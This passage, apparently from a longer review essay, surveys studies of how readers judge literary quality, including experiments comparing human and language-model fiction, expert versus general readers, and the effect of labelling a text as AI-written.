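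Subject matter also seems to affect readers' judgments. Koolen examined the survey responses and found that a love story lowered a novel's expected literariness only if a woman had written it. If the love story itself were the reason, it should have lowered the expected literariness of men's novels just as much.

Van Dalen-Oskam also thinks that publishers' genre labels affect ratings, mostly by lowering them. Her example is the Dutch translation of Candace Bushnell's *One Fifth Avenue*, which the publisher sold as a romance although its language was closer to the literary novels. The *Fifty Shades* trilogy got low ratings even though its Dutch publisher had labelled the books as literary novels. The survey didn't show any labels, so any effect must have come from what people remembered or had heard.

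A British survey modelled on the Dutch one ran from 2020 to 2022. *Comparing Perceptions of Literary Quality* (van Dalen-Oskam, Groes and colleagues, 2023) reports its first results, which show the same order of genres, with romance at the bottom, but apparently less bias against women. The two surveys used different novels, which may explain some of the change.

### What readers want from a novel

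Riddell and van Dalen-Oskam used a separate panel of 501 adults, chosen to represent the Dutch population, to find out what people look for in fiction. The 367 who read fiction said whether they agreed with six statements. Of these readers, 84% wanted to be swept away by a novel, but only 33% liked to explore its deeper layers and 30% read novels for an intellectual challenge.

Readers on the panel who wanted an intellectual challenge usually also wanted to be swept away, but many who wanted to be swept away had no interest in a challenge. This doesn't fit an earlier theory that divided readers into those who identify with the characters and those who keep their distance and attend to form. Riddell and van Dalen-Oskam suggest that some readers have learned more ways of reading than others.

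If so, a preference poll will lean towards the tastes nearly all readers share. Suppose one story is gripping but simple, and another is slower but richly constructed. Almost every voter has a reason to choose the gripping story, including the third or so who also value rich construction.

### Rating a passage without knowing the book

Reputation can't fully explain the literariness scores, because a computer can predict many of them from the words alone. Van Cranenburgh and Bod (2017), in *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language*, trained a statistical model on 369 of the novels, and its predictions accounted for about 61% of the variation in the scores. According to van Dalen-Oskam's summary of this research, adding the genre, the author's gender and whether the book was a translation raised the figure to about 76%.

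But the text also reveals much about genre. If readers marked down every romance out of snobbery, a model could learn the vocabulary of romance and accurately predict the low ratings. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen give a similar warning, and they also tried showing people the text without the author or title.

The researchers recruited 48 readers from their own social networks and gave each one fragments of about 250 words from eight Dutch novels, with the main characters' names cut to initials. The readers rated how literary each fragment was on the same seven-point scale. Four of the novels had scored above 5.5 for literariness in the survey, and the other four between 3.5 and 5.

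| Novel | Kind | Survey score | Fragment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortier, *Godenslaap* | literary | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Van der Heijden, *Tonio* | literary | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Durlacher, *De held* | literary | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Dorrestein, *De stiefmoeder* | literary | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Smit, *Vloed* | literary | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Den Tex, *Wachtwoord* | suspense | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Dijkzeul, *Gouden bergen* | suspense | 4.2 | 4.7 |
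| Appel, *Van twee kanten* | suspense | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The top and bottom novels kept their places, but the order of those in between changed considerably. Two thrillers overtook *Tonio*, which had ranked seventh of all 401 novels in the survey. The four novels by women scored about 0.2 points below the four by men in the survey, but only 0.05 below on the fragments. The two rankings of the eight novels have a correlation of about .45, which could easily arise by chance with so few books.

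The thrillers may have risen because nobody knew they were thrillers, but the readers were also judging a page of style instead of a whole novel. One reviewer had called the plot of *Gouden bergen* predictable, and a single page would hide that fault. The fragments may also have been unrepresentative, since van Cranenburgh and Koolen chose them arbitrarily. To isolate the effect of reputation, they propose showing the same fragments to two groups and giving the authors' names to only one. Until someone does that, the fairest reading is that text and reputation both affect literariness scores, in unknown proportions.

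In the fragment by Renate Dorrestein, a woman watching some children thinks, "I am Mrs Pacman." Many readers picked out this passage. One cited it to justify a 6, because it was surprising, and another to justify a 1, because it clashed with the old-fashioned language around it. Both had noticed something that was really in the text, but confirming this would not have settled their dispute, because they disagreed about whether it spoiled the writing.

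### Enjoyable and kitschy

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, put a similar pair of questions to readers of machine-written stories, asking which of two stories they enjoyed more and which was kitschier. They take three criteria for kitsch from the philosopher Tomas Kulka:

- It appeals to stock emotions that nearly everyone shares, such as love, grief or nostalgia.
- Its execution is competent but conventional, so people recognise the subject instantly and without effort.
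- It lacks artistic value, because it does not enrich what people already feel about the subject.

For example, someone might value an Eiffel Tower fridge magnet because it reminds her of a happy week in Paris, even though it doesn't change how she sees the tower.

Klinge and colleagues explain the appeal of kitsch with hedonic fluency, the theory that people like an object more when they can process it more easily. In experiments with pictures, people tend to prefer familiar symbols, typical examples of a category and clear outlines. If the same is true of fiction, a story with a familiar plot and plain prose has an advantage in any preference test over one with an unusual style. However, Klinge and colleagues cite mainly visual evidence for the theory, and a story can be so easy to process that it bores people.

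The researchers took ten stories of about 500 words from the winners of a flash fiction competition, choosing some that seemed kitschier than others. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarise each story's premise in fewer than twenty words. The model then wrote a new story from each premise alone. In one of the human stories, a man drinks on a park bench and remembers screaming his daughter's name in a playground while other parents gathered up their children. In the machine version, a father clutches his dead daughter's toy lion and a whiskey bottle, and resolves to honour her memory by changing himself.

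In a pilot study with 60 people, readers called the machine story the kitschier one in 50.7% of votes. But when Klinge and colleagues asked what "kitsch" meant, they got four quite different kinds of answer, so the 101 participants in the main study first chose one of four definitions. Each then read five pairs of stories without knowing who or what had written them, giving 505 votes on each question.

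Readers enjoyed the machine story more in 67% of the votes, with no significant difference between the four groups. Their verdicts on kitsch varied widely:

| Chosen definition of kitsch | Participants | Votes calling the machine story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to take in (hedonic fluency) | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Niche taste (quirky or ironic) | 27 | 42.2% |
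| All | 101 | 59.5% |

Klinge and colleagues rely on the first two groups, whose definitions match Kulka's first two criteria. These readers usually recognised the machine stories as kitsch but mostly enjoyed them more than the human ones. In the hedonic fluency group, readers had an estimated 80% chance of enjoying the machine story more if they had called it the kitschier one, and a 52% chance if they had called the human story kitschier. Klinge and colleagues suggest that people may like these stories because they are kitschy, and warn researchers not to judge the artistic value of machine-made art only by asking which version people prefer.

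The warning is sensible, but these results support it less directly than they seem to. Under the first definition, a kitschy story stirs familiar feelings, and part of the enjoyment comes from having them. Under the second, it is "skillfully written and pleasant to read". Neither definition includes Kulka's third criterion, the lack of artistic value, so readers could apply either one to a story they thought excellent. The 85.1% therefore shows that people can notice emotional manipulation and still enjoy the story, but not that they thought the story worse as fiction.

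Only the "bad art" group had a definition that equated kitsch with low quality, and its members called the human story kitschier in 68.2% of their votes. Taken at face value, those votes mean they usually thought the machine's story was better. This result counts against using the experiment to show that readers enjoy machine fiction while recognising that it is bad.

These readers' verdict is hard to treat as a separate judgment of quality because the definition they chose mixed quality with liking. Under that definition, whether a story is good is "a matter of personal taste", and being no fun to read is a sign of bad writing. The estimated chance that these readers enjoyed the machine story more was 90.7% when they called the human story kitschier and 28.6% when they called the machine story kitschier. Their answers about quality largely repeated their answers about enjoyment. Nobody in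 the experiment had to say which story was better regardless of which one they enjoyed.

The premises given to the model may also have made its stories more sentimental. The premise for the story of the grieving father began with "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair", so the model was told the emotions that the human author had conveyed through a bottle and a park bench. A human writer given the same summary might have used the toy lion too. A fairer test would give human writers the same premises, or give the model a situation without naming the feelings.

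Finally, GPT-4o wrote all ten machine stories, and it is now several generations old. Klinge and colleagues believe their findings represent language models in general, since GPT-4o was state of the art when they made the stories and belonged to the series used in most studies that found a preference for machine-written texts. Using GPT-4o makes their result easier to compare with those studies, but it doesn't show how other models write. They also argue that training on human preferences pushes models towards kitsch, but the experiment tested only GPT-4o's response to one plain prompt. Newer models, or GPT-4o with instructions to avoid a consoling ending, could produce different figures on both questions.

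## Why do studies of machine-written fiction reach opposite verdicts?

In the experiment by Klinge and colleagues, general readers enjoyed the machine's story more in two-thirds of their votes. Expert readers reached the opposite verdict in several other studies, and in one of them they preferred the human text almost every time. Besides the readers' expertise, the studies differ in which model wrote the texts, which human writers it competed with and what question the readers answered, so their results can conflict even if expert and general readers have the same preferences.

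### Easy poems against hard ones

A widely reported study of poetry by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) shows how much the choice of human texts matters. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes the study. Porter and Machery chose five fairly short poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, avoiding the most famous ones. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate each poet and used the first five poems it produced for each, without selecting for quality. In one experiment, people rated ten of the hundred poems on fourteen qualities, including beauty, rhythm and overall quality, and tended to rate the machine's poems higher. In another, people who knew which poet ChatGPT was imitating tried to tell the imitations from the originals and did slightly worse than chance.

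Porter and Machery think people preferred the machine's poems partly because the poems were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about whether a person or a machine wrote a poem, they complained that it "doesn't make sense" more often about human poems than about the machine's. About 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less, though those with more experience were no better at guessing.

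Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts this explanation but thinks the machine's poems are dreadful. One just quotes the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, and 42 of the other 49 consist of four-line stanzas, mostly with simple rhymes. He calculated that a short rule about stanza form and rhyme would identify the author correctly about 88% of the time. The two kinds of poem were therefore easy to tell apart, and many participants probably noticed a difference but misinterpreted it.

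Davis says it is "close to being an objective truth" that a real Whitman poem in the set is better than its imitation, but that someone might reasonably prefer the cheerful, shallow imitation. The questionnaire could do little to separate judgements of quality from personal preference, because a reader who finds a poem baffling is unlikely to score it highly for anything. Davis also suspects that Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker would have done better than the poets Porter and Machery chose, few of whom wrote for a mass audience. If he is right, readers' preference for easy poems looked like a preference for machine poems because most of the hard poems were written by humans.

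### Modelling what each reader values

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that the verdicts conflict largely because readers really do value different things. They combined five earlier collections of judgements, in which 101 readers assessed a total of 1,471 stories and synopses. For each text, they computed 17 features, such as average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how much the emotional tone changes and how easily a small language model can predict the words.

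They picture a reader's judgement as a weighted sum:

U_j(x) = w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_j17·x_17

Here x_1 to x_17 are the features of a text, and w_j1 to w_j17 are the weights reader j gives them. Suppose only ease of reading and variety of themes count. Story A scores 0.9 for ease and 0.3 for variety, and story B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A reader who gives ease a weight of 0.7 and variety 0.3 values A at 0.72 and B at 0.52. A reader with the opposite weights values A at 0.48 and B at 0.68. The two readers prefer different stories even if they read with equal care.

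To estimate what each reader valued, Marco and colleagues compared the features of pairs of texts that the reader had scored differently. They then trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to predict which text in each pair the reader had scored higher. It predicted this better than a simpler model did, probably because the features interact. For example, a reader might like long sentences in a meditative story but find them annoying in a chase scene. Finally, they measured how much each feature helped to predict each reader's choices, and grouped readers with similar results.

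The readers fell into two groups, although the grouping used no information about their training. One group was mostly general readers, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other was mostly experts, whose choices depended more on variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone. The human texts that experts favoured tended to be less cheerful and more varied in feeling.

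For four of the collections, Marco and colleagues report how often readers preferred the machine's text:

| Texts | Judges | Preferred the machine's text |
|---|---|---|
| Film synopses by ordinary writers and by a small fine-tuned model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Stories by human writers and 12 language models, from one prompt | 10 literature students | 23.0% |
| Film synopses by the writer Patricio Pron and by GPT-4 | 6 critics | 13.1% |
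| Stories from *The New Yorker* and by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

The studies with more expert judges also used stronger human writing for comparison. The business students read synopses by ordinary people, while the experts read work by Pron or stories from *The New Yorker*. We don't know how the business students would have rated the *New Yorker* stories.

The estimated weights may also partly reflect the texts, since a feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the texts she read. If Pron's synopses differ from GPT-4's mainly in emotional tone, anyone who prefers Pron for any reason will seem to care about emotional tone. But the texts can't fully explain the weights, because the literature students all read texts from one collection and some still landed in each group. Most readers in the fifth collection, in which crowd workers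 rated more than a thousand stories, landed in the same group as the business students despite reading different texts.

The 17 features also leave out much of what people read fiction for. Among the omissions, Marco and colleagues mention narrative framing, ideology, references to other works and whether a story engages or moves the reader. None of the features measures whether a joke is funny or an ending follows from what came before. The proxy for originality is crude, because it rates a text as more original the harder it is for a language model to predict, so gibberish would score very high.

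They conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Their results fit that view, but they fit Hume's equally well, since he could consider the second group better critics. A subjectivist would consider both groups' judgments equally valid. The weights measure what readers respond to, but not whether some weights are better than others.

### Giving both groups the same texts

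To learn what expertise contributes, researchers need expert and general readers to judge the same pairs of excerpts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, and have since revised their analysis. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, and paid them $75 an excerpt to imitate well-known authors in up to 450 words. For each excerpt, the writer received twenty passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway, producing 150 human excerpts.

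The researchers first tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro by giving them the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. They then fine-tuned and tested a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt. Each fine-tuned model learned to turn the summaries back into its author's prose. The training data excluded the passages that the writers had to recreate. Training and running a model cost a median of $81 per author.

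The 28 writers then became the expert judges, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited online. The judging was blind. For writing quality, both groups saw a human excerpt and a machine excerpt and chose the better written one. For style, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. Three experts and about twenty general readers judged each pair on each question.

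| | Experts choosing the machine | General readers choosing the machine | Kappa, experts | Kappa, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Style, prompted models | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

With prompted models, the experts mostly chose the human excerpt as better written, while the general readers leaned towards the machine's. Both groups read the same pairs, so stronger human excerpts can't explain this gap. With fine-tuned models, both groups leaned towards the machine on both questions, and general readers still did so by a wider margin.

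Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For experts judging the quality of fine-tuned prose, the figure is 1.87. If that meant simple odds of 1.87 to 1, the experts would have chosen the machine's excerpt 65% of the time. But the researchers divided the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the chance of choosing the machine's, the first odds are p / (1 − p) and the second are (1 − p) / p, so

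odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

The square root of 1.87 is about 1.37, so p is 1.37 / 2.37, or about 58%. The table's percentages for prompted models come from the same conversion.

The 95% confidence interval for that odds ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which equates to experts choosing the fine-tuned excerpts on quality about 52% to 63% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that both groups "decisively preferred" the fine-tuned excerpts. That is fair for the general readers, but the experts' preference on quality was modest and may have been slight. They also report that the fine-tuned model beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. That count pools both groups, and general readers supplied 21 of the 24 judgements on each pair.

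The general readers' kappa for quality on prompted prose was only 0.08, but their combined verdict was more reliable. If we treat kappa as the average correlation between two judges, the earlier formula for a panel's reliability gives about 0.62 for nineteen general readers and about 0.68 for three experts. So the two panels' verdicts were about equally repeatable, but they leaned in opposite directions.

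The experiment tests imitation and prose style much more than invention. The writers and the models all received the content in advance, and none had to plot or end a story. The competition was also uneven, since the fine-tuned models were trained on an author's complete works while the writers received twenty passages. GPT-4o's earlier training data may also have included the original passages, although the researchers checked its output and found little overlap in wording.

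### The judges' reasons

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion study from January 2026, describes the same writers, task and models and reports the same kappas for the experts, so it doesn't count as an independent replication. It differs mainly in that it uses 131 general readers and decides each pair by a majority vote of three experts or five general readers. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the machine's in 62.2% of the fine-tuned ones. The 82.7% is higher than the 73% of individual choices because a majority vote counts a two-to-one split as a full win.

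General readers preferred the machine's writing in 56% of pairs when the model was prompted and 68.9% when it was fine-tuned. The paper's abstract says they preferred it consistently, but its results section describes the 56% as no clear preference. The results section is right, because with only 150 pairs, 56% is too close to an even split to show a clear preference.

The study also analyzes the judges' written reasons. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for them. Experts wrote more, 126 words on average against 79, and more often pointed to particular lines. Two experts who judged the same imitation of Annie Ernaux objected that one excerpt explained too much about class and wealth. Both preferred the other excerpt and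 singled out its narrator's admission that she "didn't know what yogurt was".

Sometimes an expert and a general reader reached the same verdict. In one case, both read two imitations of Marilynne Robinson and chose the fine-tuned model's over the human's. The general reader called it very poetic and quoted a beautiful image. The expert quoted parallel clauses beginning "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking", and said the repetition gave the passage a rhythm that the human writer struggled to find.

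### Are experts reacting to machine mannerisms?

The gap on prompted prose may exist because experts have learned to recognise the habits of chatbots and mark them down. Chakrabarty and colleagues found good evidence for this. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were much less likely to prefer prompted excerpts with higher detection scores, while general readers hardly penalised them. After fine-tuning, the experts' penalty largely disappeared, and so did their preference for human writing.

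The density of clichés explained only 16.4% of the link between detection scores and the experts' choices, and three stylistic features together explained about a quarter. It is still unknown what else put the experts off.

A reaction to mannerisms also can't explain how well the experts agreed once the mannerisms had gone. Their kappa for quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67 after fine-tuning. If they had only been spotting machines, their agreement should have collapsed when the machines became hard to spot. Calculating from the kappa and the 58% figure, any two experts chose the same excerpt in about 84% of the fine-tuned pairs. They often agreed on the machine excerpt and often on the human one, so something other than authorship must have guided them in many of these pairs.

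A mannerism can also be a real fault. An expert who marks down a cliché because it is stale is judging the prose, as she would a human writer's, but if she marks it down because it sounds like ChatGPT, she is guessing who wrote it. Researchers could separate these reasons by adding typical chatbot phrases to some of the human excerpts and telling half the judges that people had written every excerpt.

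### Do they share a school's taste?

Another explanation is that MFA programmes teach people to like a certain kind of prose. In its simplest form, this predicts that MFA writers will favour writing by other MFA writers. But the judges chose the fine-tuned models more often, even though the human excerpts all came from their own group of 28 MFA writers. Their double role as writers and judges makes this result more convincing, because any loyalty to their peers would have led them to favour the human excerpts.

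Fine-tuning made GPT-4o write like the prize-winning authors whom writing students admire and imitate, so the reversal may only mean that the model moved closer to the taste of writing programs. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that 17 of the 20 young writers *The New Yorker* selected in 2010 as central to their generation had MFAs. They offer this as evidence that MFA writers can represent experts in general, but it also suggests that one kind of training has shaped much of what American critics reward.

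The judges' reasons also fit this explanation. The complaint that the Ernaux imitation explained too much applies "Show, don't tell", an old slogan of creative writing programmes. Some of the 21 writers interviewed after the experiment spoke bluntly about their training. One compared "the homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of American MFA programmes, and another said that many students arrive having read the same books.

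Other kinds of expert have also preferred human writing to writing by prompted models. The six experts who compared Pron with GPT-4 were editors, scholars and teachers, and they rarely chose GPT-4. That makes it less likely that only young American writers have this preference, although Pron is a stronger writer than most.

### Do they see more?

The third possibility is that experts notice merits and faults that general readers miss. The best evidence comes from the question about style, because readers could compare each imitation with the real author's passage and only had to judge resemblance. With prompted models, experts chose the human imitation about 71% of the time and agreed with one another fairly well, while general readers split almost evenly. With fine-tuned models, general readers chose the machine's imitation 80% of the time, and experts 74%. General readers seem to have recognised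 a strong resemblance but missed a weaker one that experts noticed. Readers' preferences could still have influenced their answers, but less easily than if they had been asked which excerpt was better.

There was no such passage to check judgments of quality against. If experts do see more, their reversal means that the fine-tuned excerpts were often better than the human ones. Anyone who trusted these experts when they preferred human prose needs a good reason to reject their later preference for the fine-tuned excerpts.

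Some experts doubted their own verdicts when they learned which excerpts came from a machine. One said she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that she had passed over something newer or more distinctive. Her worry may be hindsight. But it is also plausible that experts who compare short passages in batches of ten, for $75 a batch, sometimes fall back on the qualities that general readers reward.

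Mannerisms probably explain much of the experts' hostility to prompted models, but they don't explain the agreement on fine-tuned prose. That agreement could come from discernment or from shared schooling, and the experiment can't show which, because nearly all its experts had similar schooling. If romance editors, or critics who never attended a writing workshop, judged the same excerpts and made the same choices as the MFA writers, shared schooling would be a much weaker explanation.

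### Tests with newer models

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all date from 2024, and most of the models in Marco and colleagues' collections are older. General readers judged a more recent model in March 2026, when The New York Times published a quiz comparing five passages by famous writers with passages by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had seen each original and written its own version. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the machine's text, and they treat this result as support for their findings.

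*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* lists results for each passage, and they are less favourable to the machine for fiction. Claude's version got 50% against Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, 49% against Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea* and 44% against Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall*. It got 48% against a poem by Elizabeth Bishop. Its lead came from its one clear win, 65% against Carl Sagan's science writing, which was the only passage that was neither fiction nor poetry. These five figures average 51%, so they may come from a different day's count than the 54%.

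Another problem with the quiz is that its readers knew a machine had written one text in each pair. Read suspects in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people in such tests first guess which text is human and then prefer it. Someone who wrongly takes smooth prose as a sign of a human author would then vote for the machine's text. This explanation is harder to apply to Chakrabarty and Dhillon's judges, who never learned during the study whether any text came from a machine, though some may have guessed.

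Untrained readers also don't always respond like the general readers in these studies. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* was written by someone who claims no expertise in literary analysis but preferred all five human passages and gave detailed reasons. For example, the writer argues that Le Guin's remark that lighting a candle casts a shadow is literally true as well as symbolic, while nothing in Claude's version makes it believable that a fever cured in one place "will rise again somewhere". A commenter disagreed about the Mantel pair, arguing that Claude's passage about writing letters with several meanings is itself cleverly ambiguous.

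Models still have recognisable habits in late 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully machine-written texts. Two other recent models identified the right company for 98% of the stories and articles written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Experts who dislike machine mannerisms may therefore still object to newer prose, though a trace that a model can detect may not bother a reader.

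Other 2026 tests of fiction use automated scoring instead of human readers. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 judges story continuations, including its own. With human continuations set at 10 points, Claude 5 Opus scores 6.8 and GPT-5.6 scores 4.4. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) has language models extract information from first chapters by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then applies fixed rules to compare them. Neither method can show whether expert and general readers still disagree. Both groups would have to read the same complete stories by a 2026 model, and nobody seems to have run that experiment yet.

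## Should it matter who or what wrote the story?

Some of the expert judges in the fine-tuning experiments doubted their verdicts once they learned which excerpts a machine had written. In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested how much such knowledge affects ordinary readers' ratings. In their first experiment, each participant read one short story, by either a person or ChatGPT, and rated its quality and how absorbing it was. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it.

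On both measures, participants rated ChatGPT's stories higher than the human ones, and rated a story higher when they thought a person had written it. The highest ratings went to machine stories that readers wrongly believed to be human, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). In two further experiments, 905 people read a story of each kind and did no better than chance at guessing which was which. People who said they knew a lot about AI tended to guess better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. The preprint gives 1,498 participants for the first experiment, while Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives 1,682 in its account of the published version.

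Sears and Weisberg conclude that AI can produce "human-level creative work", which goes further than their evidence. General readers rated only six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Stronger human stories or expert readers could have reversed the result. The evidence for the label's effect is stronger, because the researchers could compare people who had read the same text.

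Other experiments also found that an AI label lowers ratings. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people rated ChatGPT's poems and stories for quality, creativity and enjoyment. The researchers varied the narrator's point of view and the emotional tone, and replaced human characters with aliens, animals and robots, but readers still gave lower ratings when they thought a machine had written the text. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that Haoran Chu and a colleague found the same effect even for stories that people had written.

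These results make personal taste, as well as quality, harder to measure. If a reader enjoys the same story less after learning that a machine wrote it, her enjoyment depends partly on what she believes about the author. A poll that reveals who wrote each text therefore doesn't measure how much people like the text itself.

### What readers pay and how long they read

If readers really value a story less when they think a machine wrote it, they should be less willing to pay for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 people in the United States. Everyone read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and then the same story, which GPT-4 had written in his style. The researchers let half believe that Brown had written it and told the others that ChatGPT had.

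The story is about a professor who is struggling to finish a novel and gets an email from a student who has used AI to find ideas. The researchers stopped the story just as the professor began his reply, and asked participants what they would give to read the ending. Participants could offer up to 50 cents of their bonus and up to six minutes of work transcribing text. The researchers drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much got the ending for the amount drawn. The offer decided whether people got the ending but not how much they gave for it, so nobody gained by offering less than the ending was worth to them.

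The label made almost no difference to how much money and work readers offered for the story's ending. The average offers differed by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. People who thought ChatGPT had written the story spent about 2% less time reading it, a gap that chance could easily explain, but they rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. The 36.6% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing rated the story half a standard deviation lower under the AI label, yet they offered about as much money and work for the ending.

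Abel and Johnson conclude that what people say about AI writing may be a poor guide to what they will pay for it, but the experiment may have been too small to support that conclusion. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. At that rate, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in the rating would reduce the offer by only about 1.3 cents, and the experiment could confidently rule out only reductions of more than roughly 2.5 cents.

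Payment is a doubtful measure of quality, because someone halfway through a story may pay to find out what happens even if she thinks it is poorly written.

The label also changed what readers expected from the plot. Those who thought ChatGPT had written the story were 8.5 percentage points more likely to predict that the professor would use AI for his own writing. The label probably matters more for a story about AI than for one about a shipwreck.

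### The case for judging blind

A story's words stay the same whoever wrote them. Anyone who thinks quality lies in the words will regard a rating that changes with the stated author as partly mistaken, and will want judges to read without knowing who or what wrote the story. Hume's demand that a critic be free from friendship or enmity towards the author lends some support to this view.

Abel and Johnson's results support this view. Of the participants who said they would pay more for human writing, 81.1% thought it more meaningful, 63.9% cared about writers' livelihoods and 32.5% had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. Someone might reasonably refuse to buy a book because she wants human writers to earn a living, but that has no bearing on whether its plot is predictable. Yet readers called the same story more predictable when they thought ChatGPT had written it, which looks like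 prejudice.

Some of the other changes are easier to defend. Participants also rated how far they agreed that "the narrator sounds authentic" and that they felt present at the scene. A reader may reasonably hesitate to call a voice authentic if she thinks there is no person behind it. And if she felt present at the scene when she believed Brown wrote the story, but would not have felt it had she believed ChatGPT did, then different ratings would accurately reflect her experience in each case.

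Hiding whether a person or a machine wrote each story makes a preference test fairer to machine-written stories, but a judge may still choose the story she enjoys more over the one she thinks is better.

### The case for judging in context

The writer Lincoln Michel argues in *Of Course It's Fair to Judge AI Outputs Differently than Human Art* (2026) that more than the words on the page should count. He says most people would think less of a memoir if they learned that its author had made it up, or of a novel if its author had plagiarised much of it. They would be less impressed by a photorealistic painting that turned out to be a photograph. People also change their minds about athletes who cheat and about dishes that contain something other than what the menu promised. Michel therefore thinks it is consistent to like a story and then think less of it after learning that a machine wrote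 it.

His examples don't all support the same conclusion. The diner is complaining about the menu, and an accurate menu would resolve the complaint, however good the dish is. The athlete has less ability than we thought, but he still covered the distance in the same time. Similarly, a machine-written story may be no evidence of the talent of the person who submitted it and still be as well constructed as it seemed.

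In a stronger example for creative quality, Michel imagines two equally good novels in which a band of fantasy races overthrows a dark lord. One came before Tolkien and inspired *The Lord of the Rings*, and the other was written to copy its success. Readers may be unable to tell from the text which is which, but only the first is original. A judge who knows nothing about where a story came from therefore can't fully assess its creative quality.

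Michel avoids machine-written fiction mainly because he values art as human achievement, expression and connection. He says the quality of AI art is "largely irrelevant" to his feelings about it. In *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, Newport likewise understands art as a deep form of human communication. A reader who shares these values has a good reason to choose human fiction, but she can still admit that a machine's story is excellent. Her preference is closer to a considered personal taste than to a judgment of the story.

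A defender of Michel could reply that fiction exists to communicate, so a story with no author fails as fiction however well it reads. But people can admire an anonymous poem without knowing anything about the poet or what the poet wanted to tell them. They do assume that there was a poet, and the two sides disagree about whether they need that assumption to judge the poem.

### Forgery and pastiche

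Forgery is a problem for both positions. The participants who thought they were reading Jason Brown were, in effect, reading a forgery. Suppose one of them admired the story and then learned that GPT-4 wrote it. If only the words matter, she has no reason to revise any of her opinions, even if she had praised Brown for inventing a style that GPT-4 had copied from him. If a story's origin decides its value, she has to give up all of them, including her view that the story is well paced, even though the pacing hasn't changed. It seems more sensible to withdraw the praise for originality and keep the praise for pacing.

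A story's words don't always show what its author intended. If a narrator says on one page that his daughter is seven and on another that she is nine, the author may have planned this to show a grieving man losing his grip on the past, or may simply have made a mistake. Readers will probably look for a meaning if they see a respected novelist's name on the story, and assume an error if they see ChatGPT's. Someone who judges only the words can reply that if the discrepancy deepens the portrait of the father, it does so whatever caused it. The rest of the story may also show whether it was planned, for example if the man's wife later corrects him. An excerpt of a few hundred words may end before then, so people judging short excerpts have more reason to rely on the name.

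Pastiche is open imitation, but readers may still need context to judge it. Michel notes that *Don Quixote* includes poems that satirise archaic forms he doesn't know. He doesn't hold them against Cervantes, because he knows he is missing the context. A judge who took them for serious verse might mark them down. To avoid that mistake, she would need to know something about older poetry, but not who Cervantes was.

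The fine-tuned imitations of living authors create the opposite risk, that a judge will give too much credit. A reader who has never read Annie Ernaux might admire a model for a style that Ernaux invented. This favoured neither side in the fine-tuning experiment, because the human writers were imitating her too, but it would favour the machine over a human writing in their own style.

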